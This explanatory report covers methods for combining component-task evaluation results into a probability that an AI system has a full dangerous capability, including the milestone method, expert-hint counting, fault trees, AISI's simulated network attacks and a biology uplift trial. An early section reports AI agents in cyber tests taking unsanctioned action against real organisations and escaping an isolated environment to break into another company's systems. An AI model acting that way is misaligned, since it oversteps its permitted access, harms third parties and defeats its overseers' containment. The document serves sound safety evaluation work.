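# Combining component-task results into a probability that an AI system has a full dangerous capability

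## What it means for a system to have a full capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could carry out a task that would do serious harm, such as taking over a company's computer network. Most such tasks have several stages, and evaluators often test the stages separately without ever testing the whole task. A test of a single stage is called a component task. A system has the full capability if it can complete the task from start to finish at a stated success rate, with stated resources and against stated targets. Combining component-task results means using the scores on individual stages to estimate the probability that the system has the full capability.

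By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published what *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if it does not. An international agreement to halt training could work the same way, with the capability as its trigger (the condition that obliges the parties to act). In both cases, someone has to decide whether the system has the capability.

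### Why evaluators test the parts

The most obvious reason is that the whole task is dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. The test gave AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the same month OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Carter Musheno discusses the OpenAI episode in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* and concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that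 they should not do so after such containment failures.

The law also prevents evaluators from testing some full capabilities directly. Breaking into a network without its owner's consent is a crime in most countries, and making a biological weapon is a crime almost everywhere, so evaluators have to use legal substitutes for these tasks.

Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical weapon. Because such tests are difficult and costly, he suggests designing cheaper ones for abilities that a system would need to pass them. A system that lacks a true prerequisite will fail the full task. Passing the cheaper tests is much weaker evidence that a system has the full capability, since it can pass every prerequisite that anyone thought to test and still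 fail to combine them.

Rare successes are also hard to detect. If a system completes the whole task in 2% of its attempts, twenty attempts will produce no successes about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs about 149 attempts. AISI allows its longest simulated attacks 100 million tokens each (a token is a fragment of text, and the usual unit for measuring how much computing a model may use), so 149 attempts on that scale would use about 15 billion tokens.

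When a system fails partway through a full task, it can also be unclear whether it could have done the later parts. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack centred on industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not take the failure as proof that the model was bad at the industrial part. Evaluators avoid this problem by starting a test from a prepared state, which they set up as if the system had already done the earlier parts. Every run on AISI's simulated networks starts from such a state, with a foothold already inside the network.

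### Stating the claim so that somebody could check it

The claim "the model can hack companies" is too vague to test. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that evaluators routinely treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a definition from philosophy, in which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". To apply this definition, evaluators need to define "reliably" with a number. They replace "tried" with elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that bring out the system's best performance.

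*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) expresses much the same idea as a formula, which averages the model's score over a distribution of task instances and a distribution of prompts. The model has the capability if this average is significantly above a baseline τ and remains so under small changes of wording. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire. A score from a single careless prompt is not enough to distinguish the two.

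A checkable claim specifies the system, the elicitation, the budget, the targets and the minimum success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives an example. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, using AISI's own testing setup and 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate applies to tasks that resemble those in AISI's test suite.

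Whether a system has a capability can depend on the exact system, the minimum success rate, the token limit and the targets. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" is a 32-step takeover of a small corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose the claim is that Mythos Preview can complete it in at least half of its attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. In April, AISI saw 3 completions in 10 attempts, so the claim looked false, but the same result would support a claim with a minimum rate of a quarter. In May, AISI reported 6 completions in 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model. Ten attempts are few, and a 95% confidence interval around 3 in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. Chance alone could explain the gap between the checkpoints, although the newer one also finished Cooling Tower, another simulated attack. *More compute, more capability* reports that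 with a limit below 30 million tokens, the answer is no for every model AISI had tried. Whether the claim holds for well-defended networks is unknown, because the simulated network has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

Success rates also depend on elicitation. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests AI agents on complete cybersecurity tasks, had agents restart the tasks they had failed, giving each a summary of its failed run and some targeted feedback. This raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points. The budget also affected which model looked strongest. Claude Opus 4.5, which costs more per token, trailed its rivals on small budgets but could outperform them on larger ones.

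A larger token budget does not always improve a system's results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model's results on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, hardly changed when its token budget rose substantially. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that the gain from more compute varies sharply between benchmarks and tends to be larger for newer models. They want evaluators to report capability as a curve over computing budget, because the high-budget end is informative about well-resourced actors and the low-budget end about poorer ones. A claim about a full capability should therefore use the budget of the actor assumed to be using the system.

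Success is therefore stronger evidence about a system's capability than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure shows only that the system did not succeed under that protocol, and a better-funded or better-prompted run might have. Even the lower bound applies only to the tasks in the test. If a system answers 60% of a standard question set correctly, an evaluator can expect about 60% on further questions from the same set, but that estimate may not hold for real targets, which do not come from the set.

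One reasonable objection to defining a capability by a success rate is that the rate depends on which tasks the tester includes. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses the example of a system that solves mazes. If the tester adds more large mazes, the success rate falls even though the system has not changed. The largest maze it solves reliably stays the same, so on this view it is better to report that. The objection is strong whenever someone applies a rate measured on one set of targets to another. For a trigger, though, the share of a stated population of targets that the system would defeat is close to what the parties care about. To use that share, they must fix the population in advance and measure again if it changes.

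### Success rate, credence and risk

People confuse several quantities that all look like probabilities. The success rate of the full task is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the system succeeds. It depends on the system and its setting, and more testing would measure it more precisely. A credence is an assessor's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a statement is true. If an assessor has a credence of 0.9 that a system succeeds on more than 10% of targets, the 0.9 is her judgment of the evidence, and the system might well succeed on only 15% of targets. A reader who mistakes the 0.9 for a success rate will be far too alarmed, while one who takes a 15% success rate as a credence will think there is only weak evidence that the system has the capability, when it may be close to proven.

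Risk of harm is different again. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, carry over to AI a method that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and they break down a simplified scenario like this:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The upright bar means "given that". With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the product is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Component tests provide evidence only about P(capability exists). If further testing raised that factor from 0.5 to 1, the risk would only double, to one in five hundred, because the other factors depend on who can reach the system, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues add that assessors must consider dependencies between the steps. For example, a system that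 makes attacks easy may also lead more people to try them, so the capability would raise the probability of misuse as well.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) criticises AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and none for the risk itself. It proposes multiplying how often someone starts a chain of events that could cause harm, the probability that the chain is completed, and the size of the harm. This is a fair criticism of the frameworks as risk management, but a threshold based on capability alone has the practical advantage that nobody has to forecast people's intentions to apply it. However, P(capability exists) is a credence in a yes-or-no statement, so it is undefined until someone specifies the minimum success rate that counts as having the capability.

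### The probability that the methods use

Suppose a system tries 100 targets. It gets past one stage on 60 of them, and past both that stage and the next on 54. The conditional probability of passing the second stage given the first is 54/60, or 0.90. Multiplying back gives the rule for AND, which always holds:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

If the evaluators never ran the two stages together, they might know only that the system passes the second stage on 75 of 100 targets overall. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.75 would give 0.45, which is too low because in this case the targets that are easy at one stage tend to be easy at the next. Two components are dependent when success on one makes success on the other more or less likely. Plain multiplication is correct only when they are independent, so that P(B | A) equals P(B).

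OR covers alternative routes. If either of two methods will get the system through a stage, and they work with probabilities 0.60 and 0.50, the probability that at least one works is 0.60 + 0.50 minus the probability that both work. If the methods are independent, both work with probability 0.30, so at least one works with probability 0.80. OR also covers repeated attempts: a system that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. This is another reason for a claim to specify how many attempts it allows.

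Bayes' theorem tells an assessor how far to shift a credence on new evidence. It is easiest in odds, where a probability p becomes p to 1 − p:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the test result is if the system has the capability than if it lacks it. Suppose an assessor starts with a credence of 0.20 that the system has the capability, which is odds of 1 to 4. The system then passes a test that 80% of systems with the capability and 20% of systems without it would pass. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the credence rises to 0.50. If the system had failed, the ratio would have been 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the credence would have dropped to about 0.06. If nearly every system passes, with or without the capability, the ratio for a pass is close to 1 and a pass barely changes the credence.

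### A task in five stages

A single invented example makes it easier to compare the different ways of combining results. A task has five stages, A to E. Evaluators test each stage from a prepared state, using a separate random draw of 20 simulated targets for each. They define the full capability as success on at least 10% of targets.

| Stage | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Product so far |
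|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 16 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C | 12 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| D | 15 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| E | 19 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

Simple multiplication gives 0.31, about three times the required minimum, but this result alone is not enough to conclude that the system has the capability.

The figure depends on several assumptions, most obviously that the stages are independent. Each stage used a separate sample of targets, so no target faced the system at two stages, and the results contain no information about dependence. There are good reasons to expect some dependence. An owner who guards against stage B has probably thought about stage C too. The stages are also parts of the task rather than components of the system, and the same model performs all five, with the same blind spots. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure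 rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but a modern AI system cannot be divided into components that way. Without independence, the five rates give only a range for the probability of completing all five stages.

Multiplication also requires the transport assumption, that success rates measured from prepared states also limit success rates in real use. In a real run, the system reaches stage D having already spent part of its budget, and possibly having confused itself with its earlier notes or triggered an alarm. It could also know more about the target than the evaluators supplied, and do better than the test suggested. The product also treats the task as a single chain, so a way around stage C, the weakest stage, would raise the true rate.

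Nearly all the doubt comes from the assumptions rather than from sampling error. Twelve successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even so, if the assessor starts by treating every possible rate at each stage as equally likely, updates on the five results, and takes all the other assumptions for granted, her credence that the whole-task rate exceeds 10% is above 0.99. If she instead gives those assumptions a 0.6 chance of holding, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the system exceeds 10% even if they fail, her credence is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.71. The 0.6 is a guess, and she could look for a better estimate in cases where evaluators have measured both the component tasks and the whole task.

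## How well success on the parts has predicted success on the whole

Evaluators can check a combined estimate by comparing it with the system's results on the whole task. They cannot do this for most dangerous tasks, so the evidence comes from safer ones: computer puzzles, simulated network attacks and laboratory work with harmless materials. Few such comparisons exist, and the combined estimate was too low in some and too high in others.

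### What a test from a prepared state measures

Evaluators call the stages of a task milestones when a system must pass them in order. For such a task, the multiplication rule for AND extends to the chain rule:

P(whole task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂) × …

Here Mᵢ means that the system passes milestone i. The rule holds whether or not the milestones are independent, because each factor is the success rate among the runs that passed every earlier milestone.

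A test from a prepared state measures the success rate from the state that the evaluators built, whereas the chain rule requires the rate from the states that the system would reach by itself. Suppose a system passes milestone 1 on 50 of 100 targets. On 10 of them it leaves a tidy state, and on the other 40 it leaves half-working tools and misleading notes. It then passes milestone 2 from 9 of the 10 tidy states but from only 12 of the 40 untidy ones, so it completes the task on 21 of the 100 targets. Evaluators who test milestone 2 only from tidy states would measure a rate of 0.90 and predict 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, more than twice the true rate of 0.21.

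The error can also be in the opposite direction, for example if a system continues its own code more easily than somebody else's. Evaluators can avoid both errors by saving the states the system reached in its own successful runs and starting the next test from those. But this requires the system to get that far, and evaluators may not be willing to let it if the task is dangerous.

### The milestone method and its 2024 test

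In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a procedure based on the chain rule, now known as the milestone method. It estimates how often an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools by itself) would complete tasks at which it almost never succeeds. They ran the whole task several times, and if the agent never succeeded, they divided the task into milestones. They then tested the agent on each milestone from a prepared state, based on a human-written solution. If the agent still failed, an expert gave it hints and the evaluators counted them.

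*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one of the results. The task, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and two early versions of Google's Gemini model each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The DeepMind team assumed that, before the runs, every success rate was equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. Multiplying the four rates, it calculated a 97.5% probability that the success rate for one complete attempt was below one in 2,700. Evaluators running the whole task would need about 10,000 attempts without a success to reach a similar limit. The forty short runs per model can replace those attempts only if the assumptions behind the multiplication hold.

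Suppose a system passes each of two milestones 5% of the time, so that it completes the whole task 0.25% of the time. In 100 full runs, only about five reach the second milestone, and there is a 78% chance that none succeeds. Running each milestone 100 times takes about as much work as 100 full runs, because each milestone is only part of the task. It makes the variance of the estimate about 9.5 times smaller and reduces the typical error from half a percentage point to about a sixth of one.

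Less scatter does not help if the estimate is centred on the wrong value. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested for this error in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using ten harmless tasks chosen because each step depended on the one before. Many came from GAIA, a set of multi-step problems for AI assistants. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o on six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on four. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting the later milestones from the model's own successful runs where there were any.

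The full runs were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table also shows the estimates from counting expert hints.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate (97.5% upper limit) | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only | Expert-hint estimate |
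|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Food sales data | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Volume of freon | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Collatz number sequence | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
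| Debugging a program | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Editing a script | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

With strict grading, the milestone estimate closely matched the success rate on the full task for nine tasks out of ten. The chain rule guarantees this agreement, apart from sampling error, because the agent mostly started from states it had reached itself and the grading forced it to follow the prescribed order. The result confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about tests that start from states built by people.

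The estimate fit poorly on only one task, editing a script. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven left poor work behind. When the team restarted the second milestone from a solution written by a person, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, so the choice of starting state changed it by a factor of roughly forty. The full runs cannot settle which estimate was better. Their measured success rate of 1% rests on a single success and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

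With outcome grading, the milestone estimate was lower than the measured rate on all ten tasks. On seven of them, the measured rate was above the 97.5% interval. Some of these differences were small enough that they could easily be chance, such as the Collatz rate of 76% over 100 runs, against an upper limit of 75.3%. Chance does not explain the larger misses, such as the freon task, where the agent found the right volume in 91% of its runs against an estimate of 56%.

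Højmark and colleagues attribute the gap to the method counting only runs that pass through a particular list of milestones, when an agent can often reach the same result another way or in another order. For example, a programmer with several bugs to fix can often start with any of them. Some of the gap may also come from the grading, since an agent that did the intermediate work but failed to submit it properly would fail under strict grading and pass under outcome grading.

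The method probably does worse on realistic tasks. These ten tasks were unusually sequential, and open-ended work allows many more solutions. DeepMind's own researchers found it hard to define milestones for a task involving a computer worm, because the steps depended on what the model controlling the worm could do. The success rates were also mostly above 20%, whereas the method is meant for tasks where success is very rare. The models are now old, but the method would still omit other routes if it were used on newer ones, and a more capable agent would presumably find more of those routes.

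If the only error is that the milestones omit some routes, the true success rate is higher than the estimate. An estimate above the minimum rate in a trigger would then still support concluding that the system has the capability, but an estimate below it could not support concluding that the system lacks the capability, which is what companies would most like to use the method for.

### Counting an expert's hints

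When the agent failed even at a single milestone, the DeepMind team used expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent proposes N actions, the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigned to each, and an expert picks the first one that looks like progress. If that action is number i on the list, the evaluators record log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Picking the top action multiplies the estimate by 1/2, and picking the third multiplies it by 1/12.

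The problem is that the method halves the estimate at a step even when the expert agrees with the agent's top choice. If nearly every action the agent proposes would make progress, the factor for that step should be close to 1. In the doubling task, the agent only had to submit 1, double it, submit the answer, and so on, and it succeeded in 96% of its runs. Eight steps with the top action chosen each time give (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, which matches the estimate in the table.

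Højmark and colleagues found that the success rates estimated from bits of "help" were too low on every task and showed little correlation with the actual rates. No formula for converting bits into a success rate can fix this. Adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing a greeting, raises its number of bits but hardly changes its success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a very hard one, and any formula would give both the same success rate.

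The team also had the expert count how many of the proposed actions would make progress, then multiplied the resulting shares. This gave 98% for the doubling task and 30% for the debugging task, both close to the strict rates. For the freon task it gave 24%, well below even the strict rate of 58%. The number of hints may still help evaluators see where an agent gets stuck, but it does not measure how likely the agent is to succeed without hints.

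### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI has more recent evidence, from much more capable models. Its simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to McFadyen and colleagues. The steps include exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and taking apart unfamiliar software. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

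AISI also tests models on isolated hacking exercises called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level. If it had the same success rate at each of the nine milestones, and the milestones were independent, it would finish about 6% of its attempts on the network, but it finished 30%.

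AISI's six longest isolated tasks, which each take a human expert more than eight hours, lead to the opposite error, an overestimate. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Multiplying rates of 100% predicts certain success, but GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, the network attack, in only 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, even though AISI allowed up to 40 times as many tokens for the attack as for each isolated task.

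An assessor could have predicted 6% or 100%, depending on which set of exercises she used. Both sets test related skills rather than the steps of this particular attack, and their difficulty was chosen for other reasons. AISI warns that its isolated tasks test only some of the abilities that matter in real attacks. Component tests have to match the actual stages of the task to predict success on the whole.

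The average number of completed steps looks like a better guide, because it comes from the attack itself. Suppose that the 32 steps come in a fixed order, that a run ends at the first failure, and that the system passes each step with the same probability p. Then:

average number of steps completed = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

probability of finishing = p³²

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies a per-step success probability p of about 0.976, which gives a 46% chance of finishing. It finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a system with a true rate of 46% would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a p of about 0.953 and about a 22% chance of finishing. It finished none of its 10 attempts, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. Neither result is surprising alone, but both are below the predicted rate.

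One possible explanation is a bottleneck, a single step that is much harder than the rest. A system that passes the nineteenth step 30% of the time and every other step always would complete 22.2 steps on average and finish 30% of its runs. This fits the Mythos Preview results better than a constant success rate across steps does. A system that always passes the first 16 steps and fails the 17th would average 16 steps and never finish, like Opus 4.6. An average of 16 out of 32 steps is compatible with any completion rate from 0%, if every run stops halfway, to 50%, if half the runs fail at the first step and the others finish.

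The Mythos Preview results are weak evidence of a bottleneck. Three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven averaged nearly 18 steps each. If every step had the same success rate, failed runs would average only 13 or 14 steps. Seven runs are too few to rule out chance as the explanation. The steps also may not form a strict chain. A network can have several machines that an attacker could take over in any order, so a run can collect many steps without getting closer to the end.

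Testing parts separately is useful because a failure at an early stage can leave later stages untested. Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower left the industrial stages untested, but a newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who had tested the industrial stages from a prepared state in April might have found that the model was failing only on the ordinary IT sections, and that a modest improvement there could produce the full capability.

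Small changes in ability at each step also make a large difference over a long chain. If every step has the same success rate, that rate must be 96.3% to finish 30% of attempts and 98.4% to finish 60%. At either rate, twenty tests of a single step would usually produce at most one failure. Component tests of that size could not have distinguished the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, although one finished twice as many attempts as the other.

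### Planning and recovery from mistakes

An evaluator who builds a prepared state has already chosen the route, decided what matters and removed any damage from earlier mistakes. In a real attempt, the system has to do all this itself. It has to choose which lead to follow, remember which password opens which machine, notice when an earlier step did not work, and give up on dead ends.

Irregular, an AI security company, designed *CyScenarioBench* to test these abilities directly. It separates tests of single skills, tests of one path through an attack, and tests of a full campaign with several possible paths and unexpected obstacles. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or deal with their own errors. GPT-5.5's results on AISI's exercises fit this description. However, Irregular's account is a working draft without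 scores, so it does not show how large the effect is.

Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk because they don't reveal these failures. This seems backwards, because if a system can do each part but cannot put them together, its results on the parts make it look more dangerous than it is. The tests underestimate the risk later, when a new model gets better at planning. Its success rate on the whole task may rise sharply while its scores on the parts hardly change, because the previous model's scores were already near 100%.

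AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides evidence that models can combine steps on a real system. For two weeks, AISI's engineers let several models search for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same defences as the live version. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a way to reach other users' work and data by chaining five independent steps. The tokens cost less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the automated agent's activity, although a more advanced one flagged some of it.

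This was a search for any successful attack, so it gives no success rate. It is more useful for showing a weakness of milestones. The engineers who ran the platform understood the route once they saw it, but considered it unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review. If they had listed milestones for an attack on their own system, they would probably have left this route out.

Evaluators could test recovery as a separate component. They could start some tests from a damaged state, with a wrong note, an expired password or a tool that only appears to work, and compare the success rate with that of tests started from a tidy, prepared state. The difference would indicate how much the system depends on the evaluators' preparation.

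### A laboratory trial

The largest comparison outside computing involves people with AI assistance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was success on all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

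Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These are too few completions to tell whether AI helps. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also compatible with AI access having no effect or making success less likely.

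Multiplying this advantage across the three core tasks would overstate the advantage on the whole. It would make success nearly three times as likely (1.42³ ≈ 2.9), but Hong and colleagues' model, which accounted for differences in participants' skill, gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an upper limit of 2.35. Advantages on parts need not multiply. If almost everyone who can assemble the DNA can also do the other two tasks, the completion rate is close to the rate for DNA assembly, and extra help with growing cells makes little difference.

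The trial also contains a failed prediction from parts to whole. To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers assumed success rates for each core task and a moderate correlation between two of them:

| Group | Growing cells | Assembling DNA | Producing virus | Predicted for all three | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 53% | 58.5% | 42% | 18.8% | 6.6% |
| With AI | 58% | 85.5% | 63% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

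For the internet group, multiplying the assumed task success rates would have predicted 13% overall success, and the assumed correlation between tasks raised the prediction by nearly six percentage points. The group's actual success rate was only half of 13%. Most of the error seems to have come from the assumed task rates rather than the rule for combining them. Participants grew cells about as successfully as the plan assumed, or better, but had far more trouble with the DNA and virus tasks than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

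Even the observed rates do not measure success on a whole project. For safety, the researchers made the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody used the product of one task as the starting material for the next. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Passing the three separate tests in the core sequence is therefore probably easier than carrying out a continuous project. On the other hand, the models dated from mid-2025 and some participants made little use of them, so the trial cannot show what a skilled user could do with a current model.

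### Why the estimates are too low or too high

Besides missing routes, the most important reason a combined estimate can be too low is a hidden factor that affects every stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple case. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose a system succeeds at everything on the 30% of targets that run familiar software and at nothing on the others. Separate tests of two stages would each show a 30% success rate, and multiplying these rates would predict 9% for the whole task, but the system would complete it on 30% of targets.

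Retries have a similar effect if the system can keep its progress. If a task has two milestones with a 10% success rate each, a single run straight through succeeds 1% of the time. Now suppose the system gets ten attempts, where each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. It has about an 8% chance of finishing if every failure sends it back to the start, and about a 26% chance if it keeps the milestone it has passed. A system that learns from its failures would do better still.

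Sometimes a system does not have to start from the beginning. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that continued from another model's progress, which saved time and money. If an attacker can do this, or can do the early stages by hand, the relevant figure is the system's success rate from a prepared state. Multiplying that rate by the rates for the earlier stages understates the threat.

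Other causes make the estimate too high. When a stage starts from a clean prepared state, the system doesn't have to deal with mistakes it made earlier, and tests of single stages leave out planning. The list of components may also omit something essential, such as obtaining laboratory materials or avoiding detection. The estimate can also rely on optimistic guesses instead of measurements, as it did in the plan for the laboratory trial. In the five-stage example, where every stage began from a prepared state, any of these would put the true rate below 0.31.

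Token budgets can make the estimate too high or too low. If each of five component tests has the same budget as one run of the whole task, the system gets five times as many tokens in total as it would have for the whole task, and the estimate may be too high. AISI's isolated tasks allow far fewer tokens for a part than for the whole, so a low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. Evaluators can remove this source of error by dividing the whole task's budget among its stages, but they then have to guess how a system would divide it.

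## Fault trees read in reverse

The milestone method leaves out alternative routes, but a fault tree includes them. Engineers use this diagram to trace an accident back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. According to lecture slides by Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, in a safety analysis of the launch controls for the Minuteman missile.

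Suppose a tank overheats whenever it gets no cooling water. Either of two pumps can supply enough water, but both run on the same power supply. The engineer puts "no cooling water" at the top of the tree. Below it she draws an OR gate, because the water stops if the power fails or if both pumps are broken. The two pump failures go under an AND gate, because one broken pump does not stop the water. If the power is off 1% of the time, each pump is broken 10% of the time, and these faults are independent, both pumps are broken 1% of the time. The tank then has no cooling water just under 2% of the time (0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001).

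A minimal cut set is a group of events that is enough to cause the accident, but would not be enough if any event were removed. This tree's two minimal cut sets are the power failure by itself and the two pump failures together.

### From failures to abilities

An evaluator can draw the same kind of diagram for an AI system. The top event is "the system has the full capability", and the basic events at the bottom are component abilities, such as getting past stage A of the task. She tests each ability, then works upwards through the gates to calculate a probability for the top event.

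"Reverse fault tree" describes this procedure and does not seem to be the name of an established method. The term is slightly misleading, because an engineer drawing an ordinary fault tree already "works backward" from the accident to its causes, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* puts it. The procedure is reversed in that the top event is now a success for the system, and test results are used to judge whether that event is already true.

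The evaluator's diagram resembles two established ones, the success tree and the attack tree. A success tree shows how a machine can work. Engineers get one from a fault tree by replacing each event with its opposite and swapping the AND and OR gates, so the tank has cooling water if the power is on and at least one pump works. Security engineers use attack trees, which have an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. For a dangerous task, the evaluator's diagram is essentially an attack tree with one AI system's test results at the bottom, where security engineers would often put the cost or difficulty of each step.

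Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* uses the same logic without drawing a tree. It lists several combinations of capabilities for each threat, and a system poses the threat if it meets the minimum requirements of any one combination. For example, a system that can only write deceptive emails to chosen victims is irrelevant to the threat of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, but the risk changes dramatically if the system also has basic skill at exploiting weaknesses and moving between machines.

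If the evaluator treats each ability as either present or absent, she needs to set a minimum success rate for each one, high enough that a system meeting all of them also meets the minimum for the whole task. With five independent stages and a minimum of 10% for the whole task, the system needs about 63% at every stage (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). The system in the earlier five-stage example would then count as lacking stage C, where it succeeds 60% of the time, even though its five rates multiply to 0.31. She can avoid this problem by putting the success rates themselves into the tree and comparing the result with the 10% minimum.

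Component results can also overstate a system's capability, because a success threshold that may be sensible for a single skill can be far too low for each stage of a long task. Irregular suggests turning scores into a capability level by finding the difficulty at which the success rate crosses a preset threshold, and gives 10% as an example. A system that passes each of five independent stages 10% of the time will complete the whole task in only one attempt in 100,000, unless it can retry the stages.

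### The gates

Most trees need only a few kinds of gate. The table shows how each kind would combine three independent abilities that the system has with probability 0.60 each.

| Gate | The output occurs if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the system has all three abilities | 0.6³ = 0.22 |
| OR | it has at least one | 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94 |
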